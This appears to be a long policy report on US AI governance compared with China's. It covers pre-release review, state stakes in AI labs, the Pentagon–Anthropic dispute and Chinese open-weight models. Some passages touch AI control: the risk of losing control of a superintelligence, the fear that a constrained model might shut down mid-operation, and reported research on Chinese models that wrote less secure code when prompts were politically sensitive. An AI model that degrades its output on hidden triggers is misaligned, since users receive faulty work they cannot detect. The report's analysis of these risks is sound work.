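Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made the accusation in May, before the June order, in response to the reported plan for NSA review. In his account, China's registry began as a light requirement and became a license because officials found that they could withhold approval. He expects the same in Washington. One administration might require safeguards against hacking, but a later one could ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The company would find it hard to refuse because it would earn nothing until officials approved the model.

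Events in June supported part of this argument. China's registry took more than a year to become a license, while the American government went from a voluntary program to a compulsory order in ten days. But Loesel's prediction about political content has not come true, as far as anyone outside can tell. There are some grounds for concern, because Trump has issued an order against "woke AI" and, according to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, without defining the word. If officials asked a company to change a model's political answers, the public might never find out, because the negotiations are private.

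The charge that the United States is copying China is partly right, since copying doesn't have to be deliberate. In both countries, companies now wait until officials are satisfied before launching certain products, although the written rules don't clearly give officials a veto. The United States has not adopted China's use of this power to control political speech.

There is no evidence that American officials took the idea of approving models before release from Beijing. They first acted out of fear of cyberattacks, using export controls, which they had already used against China. Rivalry with China had helped develop the legal powers behind those controls. When the Commerce Department applied them to a model that runs on American servers, it gained control over what American customers could use.

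China's registry may itself have been influenced by an American example. Sheehan found that one expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to a New York City directory of algorithms. That directory lets residents see how city agencies use algorithms, whereas China's registry gives the state information about private companies.

### The comparison with China's technology crackdown

The newsletter Interconnected instead compares the American restrictions to the campaign that Chinese regulators began against their own technology companies in 2020. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech shortly before they halted Ant Group's stock market listing. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on how the government should regulate AI, and two days later the government cut off his company's models.

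The timing is weak evidence that the essay caused the order. Fable had come out that same week, so an order prompted by a problem with the model would have come at about the same time. Amodei had also asked for more regulation, whereas Ma had complained about it.

China's campaign was also much broader. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which quickly wiped out most of a large industry. It also stopped approving new video games for about eight months. Chinese companies can't sell a game without a license, so a regulator could block every new game by withholding licenses. By comparison, the American order affected two models from one company for 18 days, and Interconnected itself concedes that "things are not that bad yet."

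The games freeze nevertheless shows that a government that has to approve every release can stop an industry without banning anything or giving a reason. Interconnected argues that the harm also outlasted the restrictions, because founders and investors became reluctant to make large commitments without knowing the government's preferences. Some moved abroad. The effect is hard to measure, and it was not permanent everywhere, since sales of video games in China reached a record in 2023. But American AI companies now depend on investors who commit tens of billions of dollars years ahead, and a secret veto gives those investors a new risk they can't assess.

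The direct effect on competition with China was small. The outage lasted between a twelfth and a fifth as long as an American lead of three to seven months. Customers could not use the models during that time, but Anthropic could still train better ones. The ban on foreign employees could have done more harm if it had lasted, because American laboratories rely heavily on researchers from abroad.

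### The case for review

Most of these critics think the government should have some power over dangerous models. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

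The strongest reason for review is that others suffer some of the harm from racing developers' mistakes, while developers who stop to look for mistakes may lose customers. A rule that makes every laboratory wait removes this disadvantage of being careful, but an order aimed at one company doesn't, because its competitors can keep selling while it complies.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress from both parties, warns that under a purely voluntary system, a major developer could decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find a risk. It also points out that agencies would collect sensitive details about the most advanced models in one place, which would make them a target for foreign hackers.

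The fault in the American system is therefore how much officials can decide in secret, more than the testing of models. Heath (2026) made this criticism in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* within a week of the June 2 order. Heath argued that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed the ordinary rulemaking process, in which agencies publish a proposal, accept comments and defend the result in court.

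### Designs that would limit abuse

The least coercive proposal is to rely on testing by CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, and several other laboratories agreed to do the same in May 2026. Loesel supports Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier's idea that companies should share models with new abilities a few weeks before launch. This needs no new law, but CAISI can't stop a release if it finds something alarming. Early testing also didn't prevent the June dispute. The government had helped attack Fable's safeguards before launch, but the two sides had no public agreement on how serious a flaw must be before a model is withdrawn.

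Congress could settle that by writing the criteria into law. A statute might let officials block a model only if it gives substantial new help with attacks on critical infrastructure or with weapons that could kill many people. It would also need to define "new." Anthropic's main defense was that other models could already do what Fable had done, and a test comparing a model with its public rivals would have addressed that claim. The statute could also prohibit refusals based on political viewpoint, which would address the most serious part of Loesel's warning.

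A time limit also matters, because officials can block a launch that needs their approval by doing nothing, as China's games regulator did. A law could prevent this by letting the company launch when the time limit expires unless officials have acted. American merger law works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to block the deal normally have to persuade a judge. Some safety tests may take longer than 30 days, so an AI law would have to allow extensions, and it could require officials to justify each one in writing.

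The Supreme Court imposed similar limits on film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), ruling that a state that reviews films before cinemas show them must decide quickly, go to court if it wants a ban, and carry the burden of proof. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing them should include free speech protections anyway. Judges have little experience with AI, but they already review classified evidence in other national security cases.

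In an emergency, officials may need to act before a judge can hear both sides. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, but the government would have to disclose them and courts could review them. It also suggests letting Congress override them. A short expiry date would strengthen these protections, because officials would have to present better evidence or let the model go back on sale.

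Milder remedies would also help. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* for options between ignoring a danger and taking a model offline worldwide. The government used one such option in late June, when it gave some cybersecurity firms access to Mythos 5 but withheld it from others. Defenders could then use the model to repair software before attackers got it. This is fair only if the rules for choosing the firms are public. Otherwise, as the Center points out, an administration could give early access to its own party and refuse it to the other.

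Approval at launch would still miss dangers that arise during training or in private use. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit development as well as deployment, with companies reporting on their compliance and independent auditors verifying it. Audits would also reduce the government's control over the evidence, because officials would no longer be the only outsiders who know why a model failed.

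These safeguards would slow releases somewhat, but probably less than secrecy does, because a company can schedule a published 30-day review alongside its own final tests but can't plan for a letter that arrives without warning. Congress has made a start with the FRONTIER Act and a separate AI Kill Switch Act, but as of late November it had passed neither, and the administration's unpublished framework remained in place.

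## State money, ownership and military demands on AI companies

A government without a formal veto over new models can still influence what companies build and who may use it by investing in the companies, buying from them, or threatening to stop buying. China's government does all of this routinely. The US government did much less before 2025, but it now owns part of the chipmaker Intel and has discussed owning part of the leading AI laboratories. It has also shut Anthropic out of military work after a dispute over how the armed forces could use the company's models.

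### How China's government invests

Chinese officials set up guidance funds to steer investment into industries the state wants to expand. The government supplies part of the capital and recruits state-owned companies, banks and private investors to supply the rest. Fund managers then buy shares in companies in those industries. A fund's announced size often exceeds the money it has. By early 2020, officials had created over 1,700 of these funds with a combined target of about 11 trillion yuan ($1.6 trillion), but had raised less than half of that.

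The same caution applies to the $138 billion national venture fund that Chan described to Congress. The figure is the trillion yuan that officials hope to attract over the fund's 20-year life. The fund is for young companies worth less than 500 million yuan, and it can invest at most 50 million yuan (about $7 million) in each. That could pay for a robotics start-up's first prototypes but not for a frontier model. By comparison, Chan says Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

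A smaller fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, is more closely tied to frontier AI. It started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the third round of China's main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund. In mid-2026 it was reportedly about to invest in DeepSeek, according to an article by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang in The Wire China. Zhang thinks the state wants DeepSeek to work more closely with Chinese chipmakers. Developers around the world use DeepSeek's models, so more customers will buy Huawei's chips if the models run best on them. DeepSeek had already adapted its V4 models to Huawei's chips.

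The state can also gain influence with very little money by taking a golden share, a small stake that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2023 a fund backed by the CAC, the internet regulator, took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. These stakes give officials influence within two of China's largest AI developers, mainly over what the companies' media services show the public.

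Officials can direct companies without owning shares in them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the Chinese approach "state steering." State-owned companies build computing centers, and government agencies buy computing services, set technical standards and draw private companies into national projects. Beijing could seize a laboratory, but the best researchers might leave and the rest might work more slowly. The article describes "over-steering" as China's main risk, because so many official demands could discourage the experimentation that made the companies useful.

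### What the money has achieved

The strongest evidence of success comes from China's chip industry. Chan reports that Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023. State money helped pay for this growth, but American export controls also left Chinese customers with fewer alternatives. Chinese factories still struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers because they can't buy the best lithography machines and have to use slower methods that ruin more of the chips.

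The waste has been serious too. In 2022 Chinese investigators detained the Big Fund's president and several of its managers on suspicion of corruption. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company that had received a lot of state money, defaulted on its debts in 2020, and a court later gave its former chairman a suspended death sentence for corruption. In Wuhan, a company called Hongxin announced a 128 billion yuan chip factory but collapsed before making any chips for sale. In January 2025 the central government told local officials to stop creating funds just to lure companies from other cities. It also told them not to punish fund managers over a single failed investment, since funds with no losses are probably avoiding the risky companies they were meant to help.

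Zhang replies that critics who focus on waste misunderstand the strategy, because a loss on one company may be worthwhile if the investment strengthens its suppliers and customers. That is a reasonable account of what officials want, but it lets them justify almost any loss by pointing to benefits elsewhere, which makes failure hard to recognize.

State funds deserve less credit for China's frontier models. DeepSeek built R1 and V4 with money from its founder's hedge fund. The national fund planned to join a later round, which was DeepSeek's first from outside investors. Moonshot raised money from Alibaba. These companies benefited from public universities and cheap electricity, but their record gives the United States little reason to copy guidance funds, especially as American laboratories can already raise far more from private investors.

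### American stakes, from Intel to the laboratories

In August 2025 the Trump administration bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which the government had already promised Intel as grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), though other chip stocks had risen as well. The government's profit doesn't show that public ownership helped Intel make better chips.

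Besides its stake in Intel, the U.S. government owns shares in mining and quantum computing companies, and it often obtained them in return for money that originally came with no such condition, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) explains. In June 2025 it took a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. The share gives the president powers that include a veto over some plant closures. China also uses golden shares, but Britain did so earlier, keeping them in several companies that it privatized in the 1980s.

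In 2026 the debate moved to AI laboratories. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax requiring the largest AI companies to give 50% of their shares to a public fund. The fund's votes and board seats would let Americans "stop what's bad" as well as share the profits, Sanders said, according to The Financial Express. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year.

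Sam Altman of OpenAI had been pitching a milder version to officials since 2025. By July they were discussing a 5% stake in each leading laboratory, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware. Ma (2026) reported that Trump liked the general idea, and that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill but acknowledged that it appealed even to some conservatives. The government used the CHIPS Act to take its Intel stake, but Axios reported that stakes in AI laboratories would probably need a new law, which Congress has not passed.

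### Public projects

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which the order describes as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one system that researchers can use to design materials, run experiments and study nuclear fusion. Private AI companies have signed up to help. The mission's purpose is to use AI in science, and the order doesn't direct anyone to build superintelligence or take over a laboratory.

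In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI and data center companies, and the Pentagon would assign its highest priority rating to the supplies they need. Congress has not created such a program.

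The commission made this its first recommendation even though, according to Chan, Chinese policymakers were not pursuing AGI. The Chinese program that Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like" is for making chips without foreign suppliers. Copying the scale of that program would mean spending more on chips, not starting a state AGI project.

Europe's main public project addresses its shortage of compute. In February 2025, the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories," computing centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One center would have at least as much capacity as the part of Huawei's Horinger site that was running in late 2026. Groups of private companies are to build and operate the centers, and the EU and member states are to pay a minority of the cost. EU governments gave the plan a legal basis in January 2026. In November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der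 Leyen said Europe planned seven centers for about €30 billion. The centers would help European developers keep pace but would not give governments a new power over what those developers release.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|
| Intel stake (2025) | Completed under existing law | Shares, but no board seat |
| U.S. Steel golden share (2025) | Completed as a condition of a takeover | A veto over some decisions |
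| Genesis Mission (2025) | In force by executive order | A research system, with no stake in AI laboratories |
| State AGI program (2024) | Recommended; not enacted | Long contracts and priority over supplies |
| 50% of large AI companies (2026) | Bill; not enacted | Votes, board seats and profits |
| 5% of leading laboratories (2026) | OpenAI's proposal; not enacted | Shares in the profits |
| EU gigafactories | Legal basis adopted; still planned | Computing capacity |

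### Would a shareholder restrain its own company?

Zhang warns that a government with a stake in an AI company may "think twice" before acting against it on safety or competition. Suppose the government owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, the value OpenAI hoped for in its public share sale. If a safety order cut that value by a tenth, the public would lose $5 billion, or $50 billion if the government owned 50%. Officials who had promised voters a yearly payment from the fund would have difficulty explaining the loss to them.

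The government already has an interest in an AI company's success because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, and a 5% stake would not add much to that. But a stake would be more visible to voters, since anyone can look up a share price and few people know how much tax OpenAI pays. A stake could also make it harder for the government to let a company fail. In 2025, OpenAI's finance chief caused an uproar by suggesting that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for the company's data centers. A government that owned shares would have another reason to agree to such a guarantee.

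Evidence from other industries gives some reason to doubt that public owners automatically put safety first. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private power plants and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalize them. The comparison with AI companies is imperfect, because most of these public utilities belonged to cities rather than to the government enforcing the law, and they were not profitable technology companies.

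Supporters of public control reply that ownership can give the public power to block a company's decisions. Under Sanders's version, public directors would hold half the votes and could delay a dangerous model before it was finished, while an outside regulator might not hear of it until launch. This is a serious advantage because people outside a laboratory know so little about its private models. But the directors would have to use that power, and they would also be responsible for the fund's income.

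The risks of state ownership therefore depend on the terms of the stake. A Chinese golden share gives officials a lot of control and almost no profit, so they have little financial reason to be lenient but can easily abuse their position. The US government's stake in Intel gives it money but little control. A 5% stake in OpenAI on similar terms would create a small conflict of interest without making anyone safer. Congress could instead tax AI profits if it wants to share them, and it could improve safety by giving an independent agency access to the laboratories and keeping that agency separate from the fund.

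The timing of OpenAI's proposal also drew suspicion. News of the 5% figure came days after the government limited the launch of GPT-5.6, and one investor told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favor. The limits can't have prompted the idea, which Altman had raised long before. But a company that gave the government shares might expect more lenient treatment from the officials who review its models, and rivals that refused might fear harsher treatment.

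### The Manhattan Trap

The commission's proposal for a state AGI program raises a larger problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state race to superintelligence would defeat its own aims. The paper bases this argument on two assumptions that supporters of such a race make. The first is that superintelligence would give the country that builds it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

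The project could provoke a preemptive attack by China or Russia, since a decisive advantage over either would have to include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. The attacker could start with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military force. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

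Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger:

1. The rivals don't realize what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing to build it, and the United States has no race to win.
2. The United States hides how close it is. But a project this large needs power plants, chips and thousands of people, all of which a rival can watch.
3. The rivals think they might win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

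If Chinese spies can steal the project's secrets, China can keep up at little cost, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

The second consequence is that a system able to defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its owner if people lost control of it. The assumption of a decisive advantage also implies that losing control is more likely. Rivals would have time to catch up if AI improved slowly, so a decisive lead requires very fast improvement, which would leave engineers the least time to find out whether their methods of control still worked.

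The third is concentration of power at home, because whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the public as over foreign armies.

If all this is right, the two countries are in a Stag Hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. The numbers are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to be greater than 50%.

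They also give an example in which racing looks sensible. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement would change their choice only if it cut the chance of China building one below 10%, so the practical force of the argument depends on whether each country could check that the other was complying.

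Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, so their argument against such a race doesn't apply to the Intel stake, the Genesis Mission or Europe's gigafactories. The argument is also weaker if superintelligence would give a country a large but not decisive advantage, because a rival would then have less reason to attack.

### Replies on security, scale and control

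Aschenbrenner expects the government to take over the development of superintelligence, and gives security as a main reason. He argues that private laboratories can't protect their models from Chinese spies, while a government project could use secure sites and vet its staff. Katzke and Futerman answer that Soviet spies got into the original Manhattan Project. They add that strict secrecy could drive away good researchers, and that putting everything in a few places would make the project easier to attack.

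Imperfect security can still be useful, though. A project that leaked slowly could keep some of its lead without looking unstoppable. Treating spying as either a success or a failure overlooks this possibility. The government could also require private laboratories to protect their models better, and pay for some of the work, without owning the laboratories.

The scale of investment needed is a weaker reason for a state project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or about $30 billion in today's money. The four American technology companies that Chan lists planned to spend over 20 times that adjusted amount on all their investments in 2026. They lack electricity and permits, and the government can help with both without taking ownership of the companies.

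The strongest argument for a state project is that it could end the race among American companies. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe fell when fewer laboratories competed. A single project would have no domestic rival, so its managers could pause development for tests without losing customers. Company executives who controlled a superintelligent system would be a danger to democracy too, and voters can't remove them.

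Public ownership gives voters control only if someone they elected knows what the project is doing. During the Second World War, most members of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president. A secret AI project could be just as hard to oversee. Even if an open project slowed down to run more tests, China might still speed up. A state project therefore makes sense as a safety measure only with outside inspection and some restraint by other countries, and the commission did not make either one a condition of its recommendation.

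### Military-civil fusion

A state can gain control of a technology without owning the company that makes it, by becoming a customer the company can't refuse. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, draws civilian technology, people and facilities into the armed forces and passes some military research to civilian industry. Universities run joint laboratories with weapons makers, state funds invest in technology with military uses, and the armed forces have opened more contracts to private companies. A 2017 law also requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a company would have little legal ground to refuse a demand for such support.

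It is unclear how deeply the policy reaches into AI laboratories. The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry. In June 2025 a senior US official accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services, but the US government did not publish its evidence. The Chinese armed forces can also use DeepSeek's models without the company's help, because anyone can download them.

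American AI labs work openly with the US military. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic has also placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for many purposes, including foreign intelligence and cyberattacks. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the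 exchange in detail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions on its use of AI beyond those set by law. In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The strategy also stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

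On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk," meaning a supplier that might endanger military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on March 3. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business.

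The government had substantial reasons for objecting to Anthropic's terms. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint are supposed to decide how a democracy fights, and a commander can't plan on using a tool whose maker may object. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic could alter a model's behavior and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He also said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more broadly that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

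Anthropic answered that it had never tried to stop an operation and could not see or shut down the copies of Claude on military systems. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to switch, and the legal question was whether the government could go further and treat an American company as a security threat.

### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, violating its First Amendment right to free speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's conduct also made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security days before calling Anthropic a threat. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in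 an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

Lin's ruling overturned a designation made under a law that began as a 2010 measure against hostile suppliers. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Hegseth had also used a second law, from 2018, under which challenges go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

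On September 25 that court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority decided that this requires no bad motive, and accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. But it held that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also feared that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

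The rulings conflict in large part because the two laws are worded differently, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, while the appeals court saw a response to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Trump's and Hegseth's posts support both explanations, since they attacked the company's politics and also demanded unrestricted use.

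Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant the 2018 law to cover deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading seems very broad, because every AI developer shapes its models through training.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The designation was still in force in late November, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely. Michael said in October that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. He also called export controls an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. The government had already used them in June to take Anthropic's models offline (Stan,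 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### Is this an American military-civil fusion?

The American and Chinese governments both want their armed forces to have full use of the best civilian technology, and both have ways to punish a company that resists. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the dispute as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security. That reading could encourage Beijing to tie its laboratories more closely to the state, and Americans would then cite those ties as evidence of military-civil fusion.

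The legal difference between the two countries is nevertheless large. Anthropic refused in public, explained why and sued the defense secretary. According to the case record in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, retired military officers, 149 former judges and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs, most of them supporting Anthropic. One court struck down most of the government's actions, and the company went on selling Claude to the public. It is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory defying its government like this, given how badly Jack Ma's companies suffered for a single critical speech.

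If the appeals court's ruling stands, American companies will keep the right to refuse the Pentagon's demands, but they will have a strong reason not to use it, because refusing can cost billions of dollars. Anthropic could survive the loss because it had many other customers and investors. A start-up that depended on military contracts would probably agree to the demands.

A company's contract is also a poor way to decide how a democracy uses autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic's limits protected people only while the Pentagon used Claude, and the Pentagon could switch to a supplier with no such limits. Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but officials can rewrite it without Congress's approval. A statute would apply to every supplier, so no company would lose business by insisting on the limits, and commanders would know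 in advance what they could use their tools for.

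## Releasing open-weight models to match China's

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because the armed forces needed the company to supply new versions of Claude. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control, since any army, company or criminal can download and use them. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights anyway, and their models have spread so widely that the US government now encourages American companies to do the same.

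### Why Chinese developers publish

The simplest reason to release open-weight models is that more people can use them. Chan told Congress that Chinese developers release weights along with detailed technical reports, so programmers anywhere can adapt a strong model for free, whereas they would have to pay for most of the best American models.

Publishing a model's weights also suits a company that is short of chips. Selling access takes chips to answer every request, so the company's compute limits how many customers it can serve. Once the weights are public, users and hosting companies can run the model on their own chips. Foreign customers who would never send their data to China can then run a Chinese model in their own countries.

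Newcomers also have less revenue to lose. Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and a free product can bring such a company fame, staff and investors. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that openness helps attract talented people and that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage. Releasing models for free evidently did not deter Z.ai's investors, since its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

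The Chinese state also encourages companies to release open-weight models. In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees write that China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who say the approach combines cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding," meaning that foreign users will find it hard to leave. State investment funds and subsidized compute help the developers survive heavy losses. The chairs see a deliberate plan to make the world dependent on Chinese AI. But the companies also have good commercial reasons to publish, and would probably release many of these models without being told to.

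Some developers have begun to add conditions to their licenses. Z.ai's license for GLM-5.3 lets people use, change and sell the model, but sets a condition for businesses that sell access to it, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The House chairs report that other new licenses require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep using it under the old terms, but may have to pay for the next version or do without it.

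### Who uses the models

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading website for open models, according to the House report as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since a model downloaded once may be used millions of times or never.

The chairs' investigators obtained better evidence from three American companies. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence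 on Chinese AI* (2026), so spending is a poor measure of how widely the models are used. The third company, Anysphere, built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot, which the public learned only after an independent developer worked it out.

Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Chinese open models now handle most of the world's AI work. This is very hard to verify because nobody can count what people do with private copies.

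American open models can also win users. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI rated the most capable Chinese model at the time. It had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own first month. Many users may care more about a familiar name and a model small enough to run cheaply than about a high evaluation score.

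### Matching China or keeping its models out

Fedasiuk describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure. The other, which includes many software engineers who use the models, warns that restrictions would make software more expensive to build. Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run models from any country. He said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones.

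The AI Action Plan of July 2025 favored matching China's open models. It argued that open models could become the world's standard in some areas of business and research, so the United States needed leading ones of its own. It left the decision to publish to each developer, but told the government to create good conditions for open models, for example by helping start-ups and academics get compute. Chan would go further and pay American laboratories to develop open models, because a company that makes money by selling access has little reason to give its best work away.

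The House chairs want both to match China's open-weight models and to restrict their use. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording a model's origin, and regular government testing of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for exceptions. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who says companies will always neglect security for a lower upfront cost.

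The two halves of this plan depend on each other. The chairs concede that no American developer has matched the price, performance and flexibility of the Chinese models, so a ban without a substitute would make American companies pay more for worse tools. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who called the investigation political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The experts have an obvious interest in saying so, but the chairs' own findings support their point about cost.

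The chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion helping them remove. Evidence from their own investigation weakens the comparison. DoorDash said it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model that was part of a larger system, but could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairs also accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk that data will reach China.

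Their argument about hidden origins is stronger, since a company can rename a model and build it into a product, as Anysphere did. They also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. That could be a side effect of training the models to avoid such subjects, but the customer would have faulty code whatever the cause. A record of each product's underlying model would help customers check for such faults and cost much less than a ban.

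### Amazon's attempt

When the chairs published their report, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the latest independent comparison they had seen, behind six Chinese models. Eleven days later, Amazon released Ergo, which is designed for programming and office work. Amazon (2026) published these scores, which give the percentage of tasks each model solved at the first attempt:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
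|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE: software work, Amazon's private test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
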